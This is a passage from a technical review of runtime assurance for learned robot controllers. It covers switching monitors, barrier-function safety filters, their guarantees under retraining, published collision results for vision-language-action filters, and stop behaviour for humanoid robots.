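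The monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds. Just after a check, the robot can travel another 0.15 m before the next one, so the monitor has to switch at about 1.01 m. In general:

$$d_{\text{switch}} = v\,(T_{\text{cycle}} + T_{\text{react}}) + \frac{v^2}{2a} + \varepsilon$$

Here v is the robot's speed, a is its braking deceleration, and ε is the largest amount by which the sensor can overestimate the distance. The next table adds one complication at a time.

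| What the monitor allows for | Switching distance |
|---|---|
| Reaction and braking | 0.86 m |
| The 0.1 s monitoring cycle as well | 1.01 m |
| A distance reading up to 5 cm too long | 1.06 m |
| A speed reading up to 0.1 m/s too low | 1.17 m |
| A person walking towards the robot at 1 m/s, instead of a shelf | 2.27 m |

The speed error adds more than the distance error because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The walking person adds the most, 1.10 m, because they keep approaching for the 1.1 seconds the robot needs to stop. They can still walk into the robot after it stops. If the 0.2 seconds do not include the wait for the fallback, which runs every 0.1 seconds, every figure in the table rises by at least 0.15 m, and the second figure becomes 1.16 m.

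The calculation contains nothing about the policy except its top speed.

### Changing the command as little as possible

Switching discards the policy's command. A safety filter keeps as much of it as it can. The usual kind relies on a control barrier function, a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. For the robot and the shelf, ignoring delays, h can be the distance that would remain after full braking:

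$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The robot stays safe if h never drops below zero. Strictly, h only has to stop falling when it reaches zero, but a filter normally starts earlier by limiting how fast h may fall:

$$\dot{h} \ge -\gamma h$$

With γ at 1 per second, a margin of 1 m may shrink by at most 1 m/s, and a margin of 10 cm by at most 10 cm/s. For this robot, the rule becomes an upper limit on the acceleration u:

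$$u \le a\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right)$$

The filter then selects the permitted command closest to the one the policy wanted:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u}\ \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\gamma\, h(x)$$

Suppose the policy wants to hold a steady 1.5 m/s. At 3 m from the shelf, the filter allows acceleration of up to 1.25 m/s², so it changes nothing. At 2 m it brakes gently, at 0.08 m/s². If the robot were still moving at 1.5 m/s when it was 1 m away, the filter would brake at 1.42 m/s², and at 0.56 m it would brake at the full 2 m/s². On the same assumptions, a switching monitor would do nothing until 0.56 m and then brake fully. A larger γ makes the filter intervene later and more sharply.

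A filter that also controls steering might turn the robot slightly instead of slowing it down.

| | Switching | Barrier function filter |
|---|---|---|
| What the guarantee rests on | The fallback works from every state in the region | Some permitted command exists in every state of the safe set |
| Work in each cycle | Look up a region or simulate the fallback | Solve an optimisation problem |
| Effect on movement | Abrupt | Gradual, if well tuned |

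Both methods keep the robot in its safe set as long as the model of its motion is right, so neither offers a stronger guarantee in principle. They differ more in computation. If the command enters the equations of motion linearly, the filter solves a quadratic program, which is usually fast. Otherwise the problem can be non-convex, and Jäger and colleagues note that a maximum solving time is then hard to guarantee. Their switching monitor never took more than 4.13 milliseconds on the robot's computer.

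A filter can also be left with no permitted command. This cannot happen in the shelf example, because the rule never requires more than full braking while h is positive. But with a person ahead and a forklift close behind, there may be no single command that satisfies both limits. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes a related problem, that making one online optimisation robust to tracking errors can leave it without a solution at runtime.

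Researchers disagree about whether filters prevent chatter, or rapid flipping between commands. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter with switching and say that filters eliminate it. Jäger and colleagues say that filters chatter near the edge of the safe set, where small fluctuations turn the constraint on and off. Tuning may explain much of the difference. If the measured distance fluctuates by 5 cm while the robot travels at 1.5 m/s, the acceleration limit above shifts by about 0.07 m/s² with γ at 1, but by 1.3 m/s² with γ at 20. With the same fluctuation, a switch without a return margin could flip between steady driving and full braking.

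It is hard to prove that blending the two controllers' commands is safe. For example, if the policy steers left around a pillar and the fallback steers right, the average command steers the robot straight into it.

For a warehouse robot, switching fits functional safety practice better than filtering, because safety controllers and contactors already work by cutting power. Aviation also started with switching. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the first ASTM standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft grew out of work on Simplex, and a second version allowed for filters.

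### Does the safety case survive retraining?

Hobbs and colleagues say that a developer can change the learned controller without repeating the verification. This would greatly help a company that updates its policy every month, because it could never finish a four-month fleet test on one version. Hobbs and colleagues add, however, that developers still need some confidence in the learned controller, even with runtime assurance.

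Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when the claim holds. They also give a counterexample. Imagine a gate that tests each proposed movement separately, for instance with a learned critic, and wrongly passes a dangerous one 5 percent of the time. When the gate rejects a movement, the policy proposes another. If every candidate is dangerous and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k candidates gets through is:

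$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k$$

That is 40 percent for 10 candidates and 92 percent for 50. If the errors never coincide, failure is certain with 20 candidates, but if they always coincide, the risk stays at 5 percent. This can happen without a malicious policy, because many planners already sample several candidates or retry after a rejection. A developer who replaced a policy that makes one proposal with one that makes fifty could therefore raise the risk greatly without changing the gate.

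Wan and colleagues propose that the gate first compute the set of movements it calculates to be safe at that moment, without using anything from the policy, and then check whether the proposed movement is in the set. The probability to control is the chance that the set contains any dangerous movement. If that chance is 5 percent, it is still 5 percent after fifty attempts, because every attempt is checked against the same set. Wan and colleagues prove that controlling this probability is necessary and sufficient for a limit on dangerous proposals that holds for every possible policy.

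Keeping the robot itself safe under every policy takes two further conditions:

- **No bypass.** The policy has no other route to the motors and cannot loosen the gate. A rule that waives the check whenever the policy reports high confidence would break this condition. The policy may narrow the set, though.
- **A design-time certificate.** The designer shows that the fallback works from every state that the gate lets the robot reach, whichever policy is driving, apart from a small residual risk.

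The chance of a safety violation during a run then has an upper limit:

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta$$

Γ is the chance that the robot's true state ever falls outside the range the gate treats as possible. η is the certificate's residual risk, and ε_t is the chance that the gate's calculation at decision t goes wrong. None of these terms refers to the policy.

The middle term grows with every decision. A gate that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. Keeping the total risk below 10⁻⁶, the hourly ceiling for PL d, would limit the risk per decision to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Statistical tests of individual movements are unlikely to demonstrate a risk that low. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a gate whose calculation involves no chance, which makes the middle term zero. The stopping-distance rule can work this way, because it turns a distance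 reading and its error limit into a range of permitted speeds. Simplex and barrier function filters also work this way when the robot's state is fully known and the model is correct.

So the safety argument can still hold after retraining, but it depends on the sensors, the fallback, the brakes and the model of the robot's motion as well as the gate. A new policy may come with other changes that affect these. If the new policy could command 2 m/s, the robot would need 1.60 m, but the monitor would allow only 1.01 m. A separate speed limiter that the policy cannot adjust would prevent this. A worse policy would also trigger the fallback more often, which wastes time and wears out contactors.

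### When the sensors cannot tell

The proof in SOTER assumes that state estimation is accurate within limits. Wan and colleagues show what happens when the sensors cannot distinguish two situations that need different decisions:

$$\bar{\alpha} + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

Suppose the gate must distinguish an open doorway from a glass door. Here ᾱ is the maximum allowed probability that the gate lets the robot drive at the glass, β is the probability that it wrongly blocks the robot at the open doorway, and δ measures how different the two look to the sensors, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. If δ is 0.1 and the gate lets the robot through at least 95 percent of open doorways, so that β is at most 0.05, it will also let the robot drive at the glass at least 85 percent of the time. ᾱ must therefore be at least 0.85.

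Better software cannot remove this limit. The site operator could mark or remove the glass doors, the robot could use only movements that are safe in both cases, or the fallback could take over at every doorway. Another option is to add a sensor that detects glass, which would raise δ.

If the policy and the monitor share a sensor, they may fail together, with the policy steering towards the people the monitor misses. The limit from Wan and colleagues assumes the worst-case policy, so it does not depend on the policy usually avoiding people. A manufacturer who does rely on that behaviour needs evidence that the policy and the monitor fail independently.

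### When the fallback comes too late

If a designer forgot to account for the monitoring cycle and set the switching distance to 0.86 m, the monitor could detect the shelf 0.15 m too late. The robot would then hit the shelf at about 0.77 m/s, half its original speed.

Physical faults can have the same effect. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a failure in the machine can change how it moves, so that the original Simplex design no longer works. If worn brakes halved the deceleration to 1 m/s², the monitor could work as designed and switch at the correct 1.01 m, and the robot could still hit the shelf at about 1.06 m/s.

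Smaller differences between the model and the real robot also matter. Jäger and colleagues found that predicting one control cycle ahead was enough when the simulated robot moved exactly as their model assumed. They then needed a more realistic simulator to work out how far ahead the monitor should predict on the real robot.

Sometimes the hazard appears late. If someone steps out from behind a shelf 0.5 m ahead, a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s is already outside its recoverable region. Even if the person then stands still, the robot can stop in time only if it approached the corner at 0.94 m/s or less. The monitor therefore has to treat every blind corner as if someone were standing behind it, which slows the robot at every aisle end.

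### Hazards outside the monitor's model

A monitor that checks only distance and speed cannot protect against other hazards. It would let a robot carry an open container of solvent past a welding station as long as the robot kept its distance from obstacles. Zheng and colleagues observe that the link between sensor readings and concepts such as "solvent" is often incomplete in open environments. They want perception software to report when it cannot identify what it is detecting, so that the monitor can respond. But this would not help if the software classified the solvent as water with high confidence.

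The fallback can also cause harm that its model leaves out. Hard braking may tip a tall load onto someone standing beside the robot, and cutting the power may make a walking robot fall. Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers of Auto GCAS, a system that pulls fighter aircraft out of dives, ranked doing no harm first and not interfering with the pilot second, ahead of preventing collisions. For example, the system does not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb would be dangerous.

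## How well has runtime assurance worked in published evaluations?

Runtime assurance reduced collisions in every study below that compared runs with and without it and in which the unprotected controller hit something. Two of these studies recorded no collisions with runtime assurance, one across ten simulated runs and the other across several hundred runs on a physical arm with fixed obstacles. In the rest, robots still collided in a noticeable share of runs. Many robots also completed fewer tasks with runtime assurance than without it.

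In an early example from aviation, *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020), Darren Cofer and colleagues put monitors around a neural network that used camera images to guide a taxiing aircraft. They followed the first ASTM standard for runtime assurance, and the aircraft stayed safe in their demonstration despite defects in the network. Later evaluations covered cars, delivery robots and robot arms.

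### Vehicles and mobile robots

Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot, which must stay within 1 m of its planned path, has the most thoroughly verified fallback of the group. At design time, software proved for each small cell of the recoverable region that the fallback would bring the robot back without letting it cross the 1 m limit. The proof took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback.

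The researchers then sabotaged the main controller by reversing its turning rate. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m, even with the monitor's lookahead set to only one control cycle (0.05 seconds). The same setting failed badly on the physical robot. The table adds up the results for three fallback arrangements on circular tracks of three curvatures.

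| How far ahead the monitor looked | Times the fallback took over | Times the robot left the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The proof is correct for a robot that reaches the commanded speed and turning rate instantly and whose wheels never slip. Looking further ahead makes the monitor switch earlier, which leaves room for the delays of a real machine. But Jäger and colleagues found a suitable horizon by trial, so the physical robot's safety depends on a tested margin as well as the proof. Seventy takeovers without a violation are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 4 percent per takeover, at 95 percent confidence. All three violations at 0.5 seconds happened in the arrangement with two fallbacks, where the monitor can switch to the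 faster fallback during a recovery.

The imitation-trained network drove only three runs on an urban test track, using a horizon of 0.6 seconds. It stayed within 0.41 m of the path, and the fallback took over about once per run, for 1.05 seconds at most. These figures exclude takeovers at the start and end of the track, which Jäger and colleagues attribute to breaks in the path data. They report no runs without the fallback, so the results don't show whether the network would have left the path without it.

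Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, did count collisions. Their learned controller is TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving network, in the driving simulator CARLA. A separate safety layer groups lidar returns by their geometry, and the researchers can state which obstacles it is certain to detect:

$$y \ge kx + b$$

Here y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm. They use this to derive a speed below which the car can always brake in time.

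To imitate a missed obstacle, the researchers recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle in the lane. The car hit the obstacle in all ten runs without runtime assurance and in none of the ten runs with it. Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26 percent, so the safety proof is stronger evidence than the test results. The proof assumes that obstacles stand still and the sensors work, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

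The protected car also never reached its destination, because it stopped in front of the obstacle and the run ended there. In a second test, the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger. The car finished all ten runs without protection, but only one with Perception Simplex, an older design that brakes for nearby obstacles in any lane. It finished seven with Synergistic Simplex, because that design's safety layer takes the lane boundaries from the learned network and releases the throttle instead of braking for an obstacle in the next lane.

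The safety layer therefore depends on an unverified input. Bansal and colleagues allow this only if lane detection and obstacle detection do not feed into each other, and they argue that a car with faulty lane detection is in danger anyway. But both outputs come from one network, so low sun or a dirty lens could corrupt both at once. By the researchers' formula, the new design protects less than the older one when both functions fail together. If, for illustration, each fault has a 50 percent chance of passing to the next component, such a double failure makes the system fail in 75 percent of cases without protection, 62.5 percent with the new design and 50 percent with the older one.

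The design also alerts the learned planner to obstacles it missed, so that it can steer around them. TransFuser++ cannot accept these alerts. With a different planner in the nuPlan simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 runs past an obstacle in its lane.

A car can also drive safely and still fail to complete its mission. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) built a monitor that rejects a command if it would make the car miss a checkpoint, enter a restricted zone or run out of its travel budget. Most of their tests used a rule-based planner with deliberate faults. In a pilot of 36 simulated runs per method, a network trained by reinforcement learning chose the manoeuvres. It completed 28 percent of its missions without a monitor, 25 percent with a monitor that checked only driving safety, and 75 percent with the mission monitor.

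Tsai and Hariri report no collision rate, but they analyse 30 failed missions from the main tests, which had 108 runs per method. The fallback had taken over in all 30, and 24 of them, more than a fifth of the 108 runs, involved a failure of driving safety. The monitor usually detected the problem, but the fallback, which slows the car and keeps it in lane, could not always solve it, especially in dense traffic.

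### Filters on vision-language-action models

Most recent evaluations put a safety filter on a VLA that moves a robot arm. Several use SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks with an added obstacle near the target object or in the arm's way. Three of the studies below ran the same VLA, π0.5, without a filter on the SafeLIBERO tasks with fixed obstacles. They counted collisions in 77, 82 and 83 percent of runs, and task success ranged from 49 to 60 percent. Because the studies use different counting rules, small differences between their filters' results mean little.

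Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protect the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Their filter needs a barrier function that fits the scene, and it computes one from a map of occupied space by solving Poisson's equation:

$$\nabla^2 h = f < 0 \ \text{in free space}, \qquad h = 0 \ \text{on obstacle surfaces}$$

The solution is positive wherever the arm may go and falls smoothly to zero at every surface. One update takes 262 milliseconds on a 1 cm grid across the whole workspace. Using a 3 cm grid with a finer one around the task reduces this to 8.5 milliseconds, which is fast enough to follow moving obstacles.

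Across 1,600 runs per method, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1 to 91.2 percent when it protected both the arm and the held object. When it protected the arm alone, the share was 76.7 percent.

In principle, a filter that covers everything should allow no collisions. Wilkinson and colleagues give three reasons for the remaining 8.8 percent collision rate. The sensors may never detect an obstacle, a held object may slip in the gripper, and the simulator sometimes registers contact with invisible shapes larger than the visible object, which throws the arm off its commanded motion. They exclude contacts that involve only these invisible shapes. This left 41 percent of the filtered policy's recorded collisions, compared with 89 percent of the unfiltered policy's. Counting every recorded collision would therefore put the filtered rate at roughly 21 percent, still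 far below the unfiltered rate.

The filter in these tests used noise-free simulated perception. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran it on a physical Franka arm with two lidars and two stereo cameras, and it kept clear of clutter, a ball and a person who interfered with the task. They don't report how many trials they ran, so the demonstration shows that the system can run on hardware but not how often it fails.

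A filter must identify the object the robot is supposed to touch, or it will block the grasp. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify this object from the policy itself. Their system, KNOWS, uses one attention head, a component of the network that weights parts of the image, and takes the object with the most weight as the target. It treats everything else as an obstacle and updates the positions at every step.

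With fixed obstacles, KNOWS cut the average collision rate across the published results from 82 to 27 percent. A simpler filter that received the true obstacle shape at the start did better, at 21 percent. When the obstacles moved, the simpler filter's information soon went out of date and its collision rate rose to 71 percent, while KNOWS stayed at 27 percent. KNOWS protects only the gripper, so the robot's elbow can still hit something.

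KNOWS has a weakness that the benchmark does not test. Wan and colleagues require that a policy be unable to loosen the gate that checks it, but in KNOWS the policy's attention determines which object the filter ignores. If the policy mistook a person's hand for the cup it had to pick up, and the perception software tracked the hand as an object, the filter could stop protecting the hand just as the arm reached for it. Timing is also tight, since the filter takes an average of 49.3 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond cycle.

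*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) tests a filter that represents the robot's gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids. The filter fits another ellipsoid to the hazard at the start and updates that ellipsoid's position by tracking points in the camera image. Over six conditions with 624 runs each, the collision rate fell from 65.6 to 27.3 percent, where a collision means that the hazard moved more than 1 mm from where it should have been. The rate of recorded contact between robot and hazard fell from 53.9 to 13.2 percent.

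Agarwal and Raghunathan also measured how much of the remaining problem comes from perception, using a hazard that moves 300 mm and stops:

| What the filter knew about the hazard | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% |
| Its position at the start | 30.3% |
| Its position as tracked by camera | 22.4% |
| Its exact shape and true motion | 18.4% |

Knowing the hazard's exact shape and motion would therefore lower the collision rate by only about four points, and better tracking alone would lower it by about two. Most of the remaining collisions happened even when the filter had perfect information, perhaps because it doesn't protect the upper arm and only approximates how the arm's joints will move. When the filter finds no permitted command, it lets the policy's original command through, whereas a safety engineer would want that command blocked.

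In six of the 624 runs in one test, a vision-language model gave the hazard the same plausible but wrong name, so the filter guarded the wrong object. A systematic failure this rare has little effect on the average result.

A physical SO-101, a small tabletop arm, touched the hazard in 11 of 16 runs without the filter and 3 of 16 with it. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but the true contact rate with the filter could be from 4 to 46 percent.

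The filters described so far enforce distances. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter intended to follow written rules, such as "avoid the milk box". One neural network estimates whether a proposed action will lead to a violation, and another proposes replacements. The underlying controller completes the task without taking the rule into account. The filter distinguished between objects in a separate grasping test, where the arm touched a permitted object in 74 percent of runs and the forbidden one in 26 percent.

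But it is much less reliable than the geometric filters. Over 50 scenes where the robot had to move a block, the collision rate fell only from 76 to 46 percent. In a wiping task, it fell from 84 to 72 percent when the filter used camera images, and to 48 percent when the filter was given the true positions. In the separate grasping test, the collision rate doubled to 52 percent with objects that were not in the filter's training data.

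A general-purpose vision-language model would not be a ready substitute. Tabbara and colleagues tested how well eleven of these models detect rule violations already present in a scene, and the model with the highest overall accuracy detected 56 percent of the violations.

### What 8.8 percent means beside PL d

VLPSA's remaining 8.8 percent collision rate is measured per run, while PL d limits dangerous failures per hour. If each run took a minute, that rate would mean about five collisions an hour, or five million times the PL d ceiling of 10⁻⁶. This comparison is unfavorable to the filter because SafeLIBERO puts an obstacle near the robot's task in every run, and a real workplace would not.

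A fairer measure is how often the filter fails when the robot needs it. About 77 in 100 runs ended in a collision without the filter and about 9 in 100 with it, so the filter failed in roughly one of every nine cases where it was needed. This is approximate, because the filter also changes the arm's path and can cause new collisions. At that failure rate, the robot would stay below the PL d ceiling only if it needed protection at most about once every 13 years.

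The 8.8 percent figure is also not a PFHD, because the simulated hardware was working in these runs. A manufacturer would have to treat the collisions as systematic failures, find their causes and remove them. Most of the collisions would also matter less than the loss of a safety function around people, since the arm hit household objects, and the benchmark doesn't measure force.

### What the protection costs

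Unnecessary interventions are a common problem, though the nine unnecessary stops in ten runs with Perception Simplex are an extreme case. On routes without injected faults, Tsai and Hariri's monitor rejected between 1 and 11 percent of good commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. It rejected 8 percent at the horizon they recommend.

A robot can also avoid the obstacle but fail to finish its task. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with fixed hazards, the share of such runs rose from 1.5 to 21.9 percent when the filter guarded the arm. Tabbara and colleagues saw larger losses. With camera images, the share of blocks delivered fell from 100 to 40 percent, and the share of dirt wiped away fell from 62 to 6 percent. The wiping robot still collided in 72 percent of runs, so the filter helped it very little.

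With VLPSA, overall task success rose from 49.1 to 55.5 percent, because a collision often causes the task to fail. But in tasks that varied the target object, success fell from 49.5 to 39.0 percent. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a policy that repeatedly tries to pick up an object the filter prevents it from touching. Their version of an older filter, which guards only the gripper, completed 68.1 percent of tasks overall but had three times as many collisions as VLPSA. The two filters completed about the same number of tasks without a collision, so VLPSA, the stricter filter, mainly caused safe failures in tasks that would otherwise have succeeded with a collision.

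*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) investigated why policies struggle after a correction. A policy trained by imitation learns only from the situations in its demonstrations. If every demonstration goes straight to the goal and the filter pushes the arm to one side, the policy is in a situation its training didn't cover, and its next actions may make no sense.

The tests used a physical Franka arm, with an obstacle on the direct path in every run and 200 demonstrations for each policy. Without a filter, π0.5 and a second VLA, GR00T N1.5, collided every time. With a filter on the gripper, neither collided. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the arm completed its task, whether or not it hit something.

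| Policy and task | Direct demonstrations, no filter | Direct demonstrations, filter | Varied paths, filter | Paths around obstacles, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge into basket | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, close drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge into basket | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, close drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The filter nearly stopped π0.5 from working, but training on more varied demonstrations restored its performance. The demonstrators didn't have to know where the obstacles would be. In the "varied paths" column, they reached the goal by curved or sideways routes on a table with no obstacles. This remedy is easy, and the gain is large enough to be convincing even with 20 runs per cell. With two obstacles at once or an unfamiliar object, π0.5 completed at least 55 percent of its runs after the more varied training, compared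 with 5 percent or less after the original training.

π0.5 still needed the filter after training on the varied paths. With the filter off, it avoided collisions in 80 percent of runs on the sponge task, and in 50 percent when the researchers changed the obstacles.

Römer and colleagues' filter avoids the problem by braking the arm along its planned path, which keeps it in positions the policy planned. But if an obstacle stays on that path, the arm can't continue until the obstacle moves.

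### The studies side by side

Each arrow points from the result without protection to the result with it. Runs marked "physical" used a real robot, and all others were simulated. The KNOWS figures are averages over four groups of tasks.

| Test | Controller and protection | Runs per method | Collisions | Interventions | Task success | What the monitor used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | Imitation-trained path tracker, verified path follower | 3, physical | Not counted, no path violation with protection | About 1 per run | Not reported | Own position estimate |
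| Synergistic Simplex, obstacle in lane | TransFuser++, braking | 10 | 10 → 0 runs | 10 runs stopped | 0 → 0 runs | Lidar and learned lane detection |
| Synergistic Simplex, obstacle in next lane | TransFuser++, braking or throttle release | 10 | 0 → 0 runs | 3 runs stopped | 10 → 7 runs | Lidar and learned lane detection |
| Mission monitor | Reinforcement-learned driver, slowing and lane-keeping | 36 | Not reported | 7.3 per run | 28% → 75% | Simulator state, no perception described |
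| VLPSA | π0.5, filter on whole arm and held object | 1,600 | 76.9% → 8.8% | Not reported | 49.1% → 55.5% | Noise-free simulated perception |
| KNOWS, fixed obstacles | π0.5, filter on gripper | 1,600 | 82.3% → 27.4% | Not reported | 56.4% → 69.3% | Own perception |
| KNOWS, moving obstacles | π0.5, filter on gripper | 800 | 76.3% → 26.9% | Not reported | 69.4% → 69.1% | Own perception |
| Multi-link filter, fixed hazards | π0.5, filter on gripper, wrist and forearm | 1,600 | 83.4% → 27.0% | About a quarter of steps | 60.0% → 60.3% | Own perception |
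| Multi-link filter, six hazard conditions | π0.5, same filter | 3,744 | 65.6% → 27.3% | About a quarter of steps | 62.9% → 61.4% | Own perception |
| Multi-link filter, SO-101 arm | π0.5, same filter | 16, physical | 11 → 3 runs | Not reported | 13 → 11 runs | Own perception |
| Written rules, moving a block | Rule-blind controller, learned filter | 50 | 76% → 46% | 18% of steps | 100% → 40% | Own perception |
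| Written rules, moving a block | Rule-blind controller, learned filter | 50 | 76% → 46% | 9% of steps | 100% → 60% | True positions |
| Written rules, wiping | Rule-blind controller, learned filter | 50 | 84% → 72% | 13% of steps | 62% → 6% | Own perception |
| Written rules, wiping | Rule-blind controller, learned filter | 50 | 84% → 48% | 19% of steps | 62% → 9% | True positions |
| InteR-VLA, sponge task | π0.5 with direct demonstrations, filter on gripper | 20, physical | 20 → 0 runs | Not reported | 30% → 5% | Own perception |

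Three of the eight studies, those on VLPSA, KNOWS and InteR-VLA, do not report how often the protection intervened. A manufacturer would need that figure to allow for wear. A policy that needs correcting in a quarter of its steps relies heavily on the filter.

### Proved or only tested

Only two of these designs have a fallback backed by a proof. The delivery robot's proof covers every state in the recoverable region, within an idealised model of the robot's motion. The Synergistic Simplex proof covers braking for stationary obstacles that the lidar is certain to detect, provided the sensors and brakes work. Both guarantees held in simulations that matched their assumptions. Of the two designs, researchers then tested only the delivery robot on hardware, where the shorter horizons failed.

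VLPSA and InteR-VLA have no separate fallback controller. Their guarantees come from the barrier function and hold if the perception software locates obstacles correctly and the arm follows its commands closely. VLPSA's results include cases where those conditions failed. InteR-VLA's argument covers the gripper but not the rest of the arm.

The evidence for the remaining designs is experimental. Agarwal and Raghunathan set out the conditions for a proof, explain that the deployed system does not meet them, and treat the drop in collisions as a test result. Park and colleagues call their barrier a practical safety margin. Their filter stops the arm if it finds no safe command, but nobody has proved that a stopped arm is safe from an object moving towards it. Tsai and Hariri only tested their fallback. Tabbara and colleagues say that their filter gives no guarantee, and its replacement actions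 also come from a neural network, so a designer would have to justify a second learned component.

None of the studies computed a PFHD or claimed a Performance Level, and they couldn't have done so from their experiments, which didn't measure hardware failure rates or diagnostic coverage. The studies used ordinary computers. Agarwal and Raghunathan ran the policy and the filter on different parts of the same laptop processor, which makes it hard to show that a fault in one cannot disable the other.

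Even the cleanest record is too short to show compliance with these standards. Huang and colleagues' filters had no collisions in 960 physical runs, including the tests with changed obstacles. If each run took a minute, that is 16 hours of operation. At 95 percent confidence, the collision rate could still be as high as 0.19 per hour, about 190,000 times the limit for PL d.

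## What if the robot cannot safely be switched off?

Runtime assurance needs a fallback that works when the rest of the robot has failed. On a wheeled robot such as the MiR600, spring-applied brakes are enough, because they hold the robot still without electricity or software. A two-legged robot stays up by constantly adjusting its joints and foot placement, so it falls if the motors lose power while it is walking.

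The fall can be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop (Machine Design, *Beyond the Collision*). Agility Robotics' newest humanoid, Digit 5, weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人*, 2026). If its centre of mass dropped 0.8 m, the fall would release about 1,000 joules, as much as a 50 kg sack dropped from 2 m.

Having four legs reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Rainbow Robotics warns that the emergency button on its four-legged RBQ cuts power to all motors but does not lock the legs, so the robot can still slide on stairs, slopes or slippery floors.

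### Balance as a safety function

A walking humanoid's safe state is usually a balanced stand, which lasts only as long as the balance controller works. Machinery standards assume that a machine becomes safe when its power is off, and Ding and colleagues call this mismatch the "fail-passive gap". Keeping a humanoid upright near people fits the definition of a safety function, since a failure immediately raises the risk of injury. This function has to work whenever the robot is on its feet, whereas the MiR600's brakes only have to work when triggered.

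The balance controller is often also a neural network. NVIDIA describes how Agility trains Digit's whole-body control models in simulation before using them in warehouses and factories. Such a network raises the same questions about diagnostic coverage, redundancy and proof as a navigation policy. A manufacturer can avoid most of these questions for a navigation policy by adding a simple fallback, but the balance controller is part of the fallback. A backup for it would have to take over mid-step and keep the robot upright.

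Agility Robotics has already seen a protective measure create a new hazard. Its *Built for the Real World* says that engineers once connected Digit to an external safety controller, and the robot would fall if it lost contact with that controller. They later put a safety PLC on the robot and added a Category 1 stop, so that Digit could come to a controlled halt before losing power.

### The Siemens test cell

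In a feasibility study published in August 2026, Ding and colleagues built a conventional safety system around a Unitree G1 humanoid to find out where the existing standards stop being enough. The robot carries a one-inch cube between two stations in a semi-enclosed area of 3 by 1.5 m. A conveyor closes off most of the area, and a light curtain guards the open side. A stop works like this:

1. Someone interrupts the light curtain or presses the emergency stop.
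2. An input module passes the signal to a safety PLC, which issues a stop command.
3. The command travels over industrial Wi-Fi using PROFIsafe, a protocol that adds sequence numbers, checksums and a watchdog timer to each exchange. These reveal lost or corrupted messages, so the safety argument doesn't rely on the radio link itself.
4. A software PLC on the robot's own Linux computer receives the command and tells the walking policy to halt.
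5. The walking policy brings the robot to a balanced stand and holds it there. The robot may move again only after someone resets the system by hand.

The cell has no contactors to cut the G1's power. The robot stops when its lidar detects an obstacle, but Ding and colleagues leave this function out of the safety argument because nobody has established its performance level, its diagnostic coverage or its independence from the other software.

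The G1's stop has been tentatively compared to Category 1, which ends with the power off, but Category 2 seems a closer match as long as the robot remains standing under power.

Each stage adds to the response time:

| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Configured |
| Safety PLC completes its cycle | 15–40 ms | Measured |
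| Wireless transmission | 30–39 ms, watchdog limit 192 ms | Measured, limit configured |
| Robot's computer receives the command | 5–20 ms | Measured |
| Robot comes to a stable stand | 0.3–1.0 s | Measured |

The longest times add up to about 1.1 seconds, and the robot's own stop takes up almost 90 percent of that.

A robot can slow down quickly when both feet are on the ground. It takes longer to stop if the command arrives in the middle of a step, because it generally has to put the raised foot down in the right place before it can stand still. Braking harder doesn't necessarily help, since stopping too abruptly can topple the robot. Ding and colleagues therefore want designers to use the stopping time measured from the worst moment in a step.

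### How far back the light curtain must stand

The response time determines how far the light curtain has to be from the hazard. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective equipment, uses this formula:

$$S = K\,T + C$$

S is the minimum distance, K is a fixed approach speed and T is the total time from detection to standstill. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach through the curtain before it is detected. For a walking person, K is 1,600 mm/s, so with the G1's response time:

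$$1600\ \text{mm/s} \times 1.1\ \text{s} = 1760\ \text{mm}$$

That is 1.76 m before any allowance for reaching through. The allowance is 8(d − 14) mm, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects objects down to 30 mm would add 128 mm.

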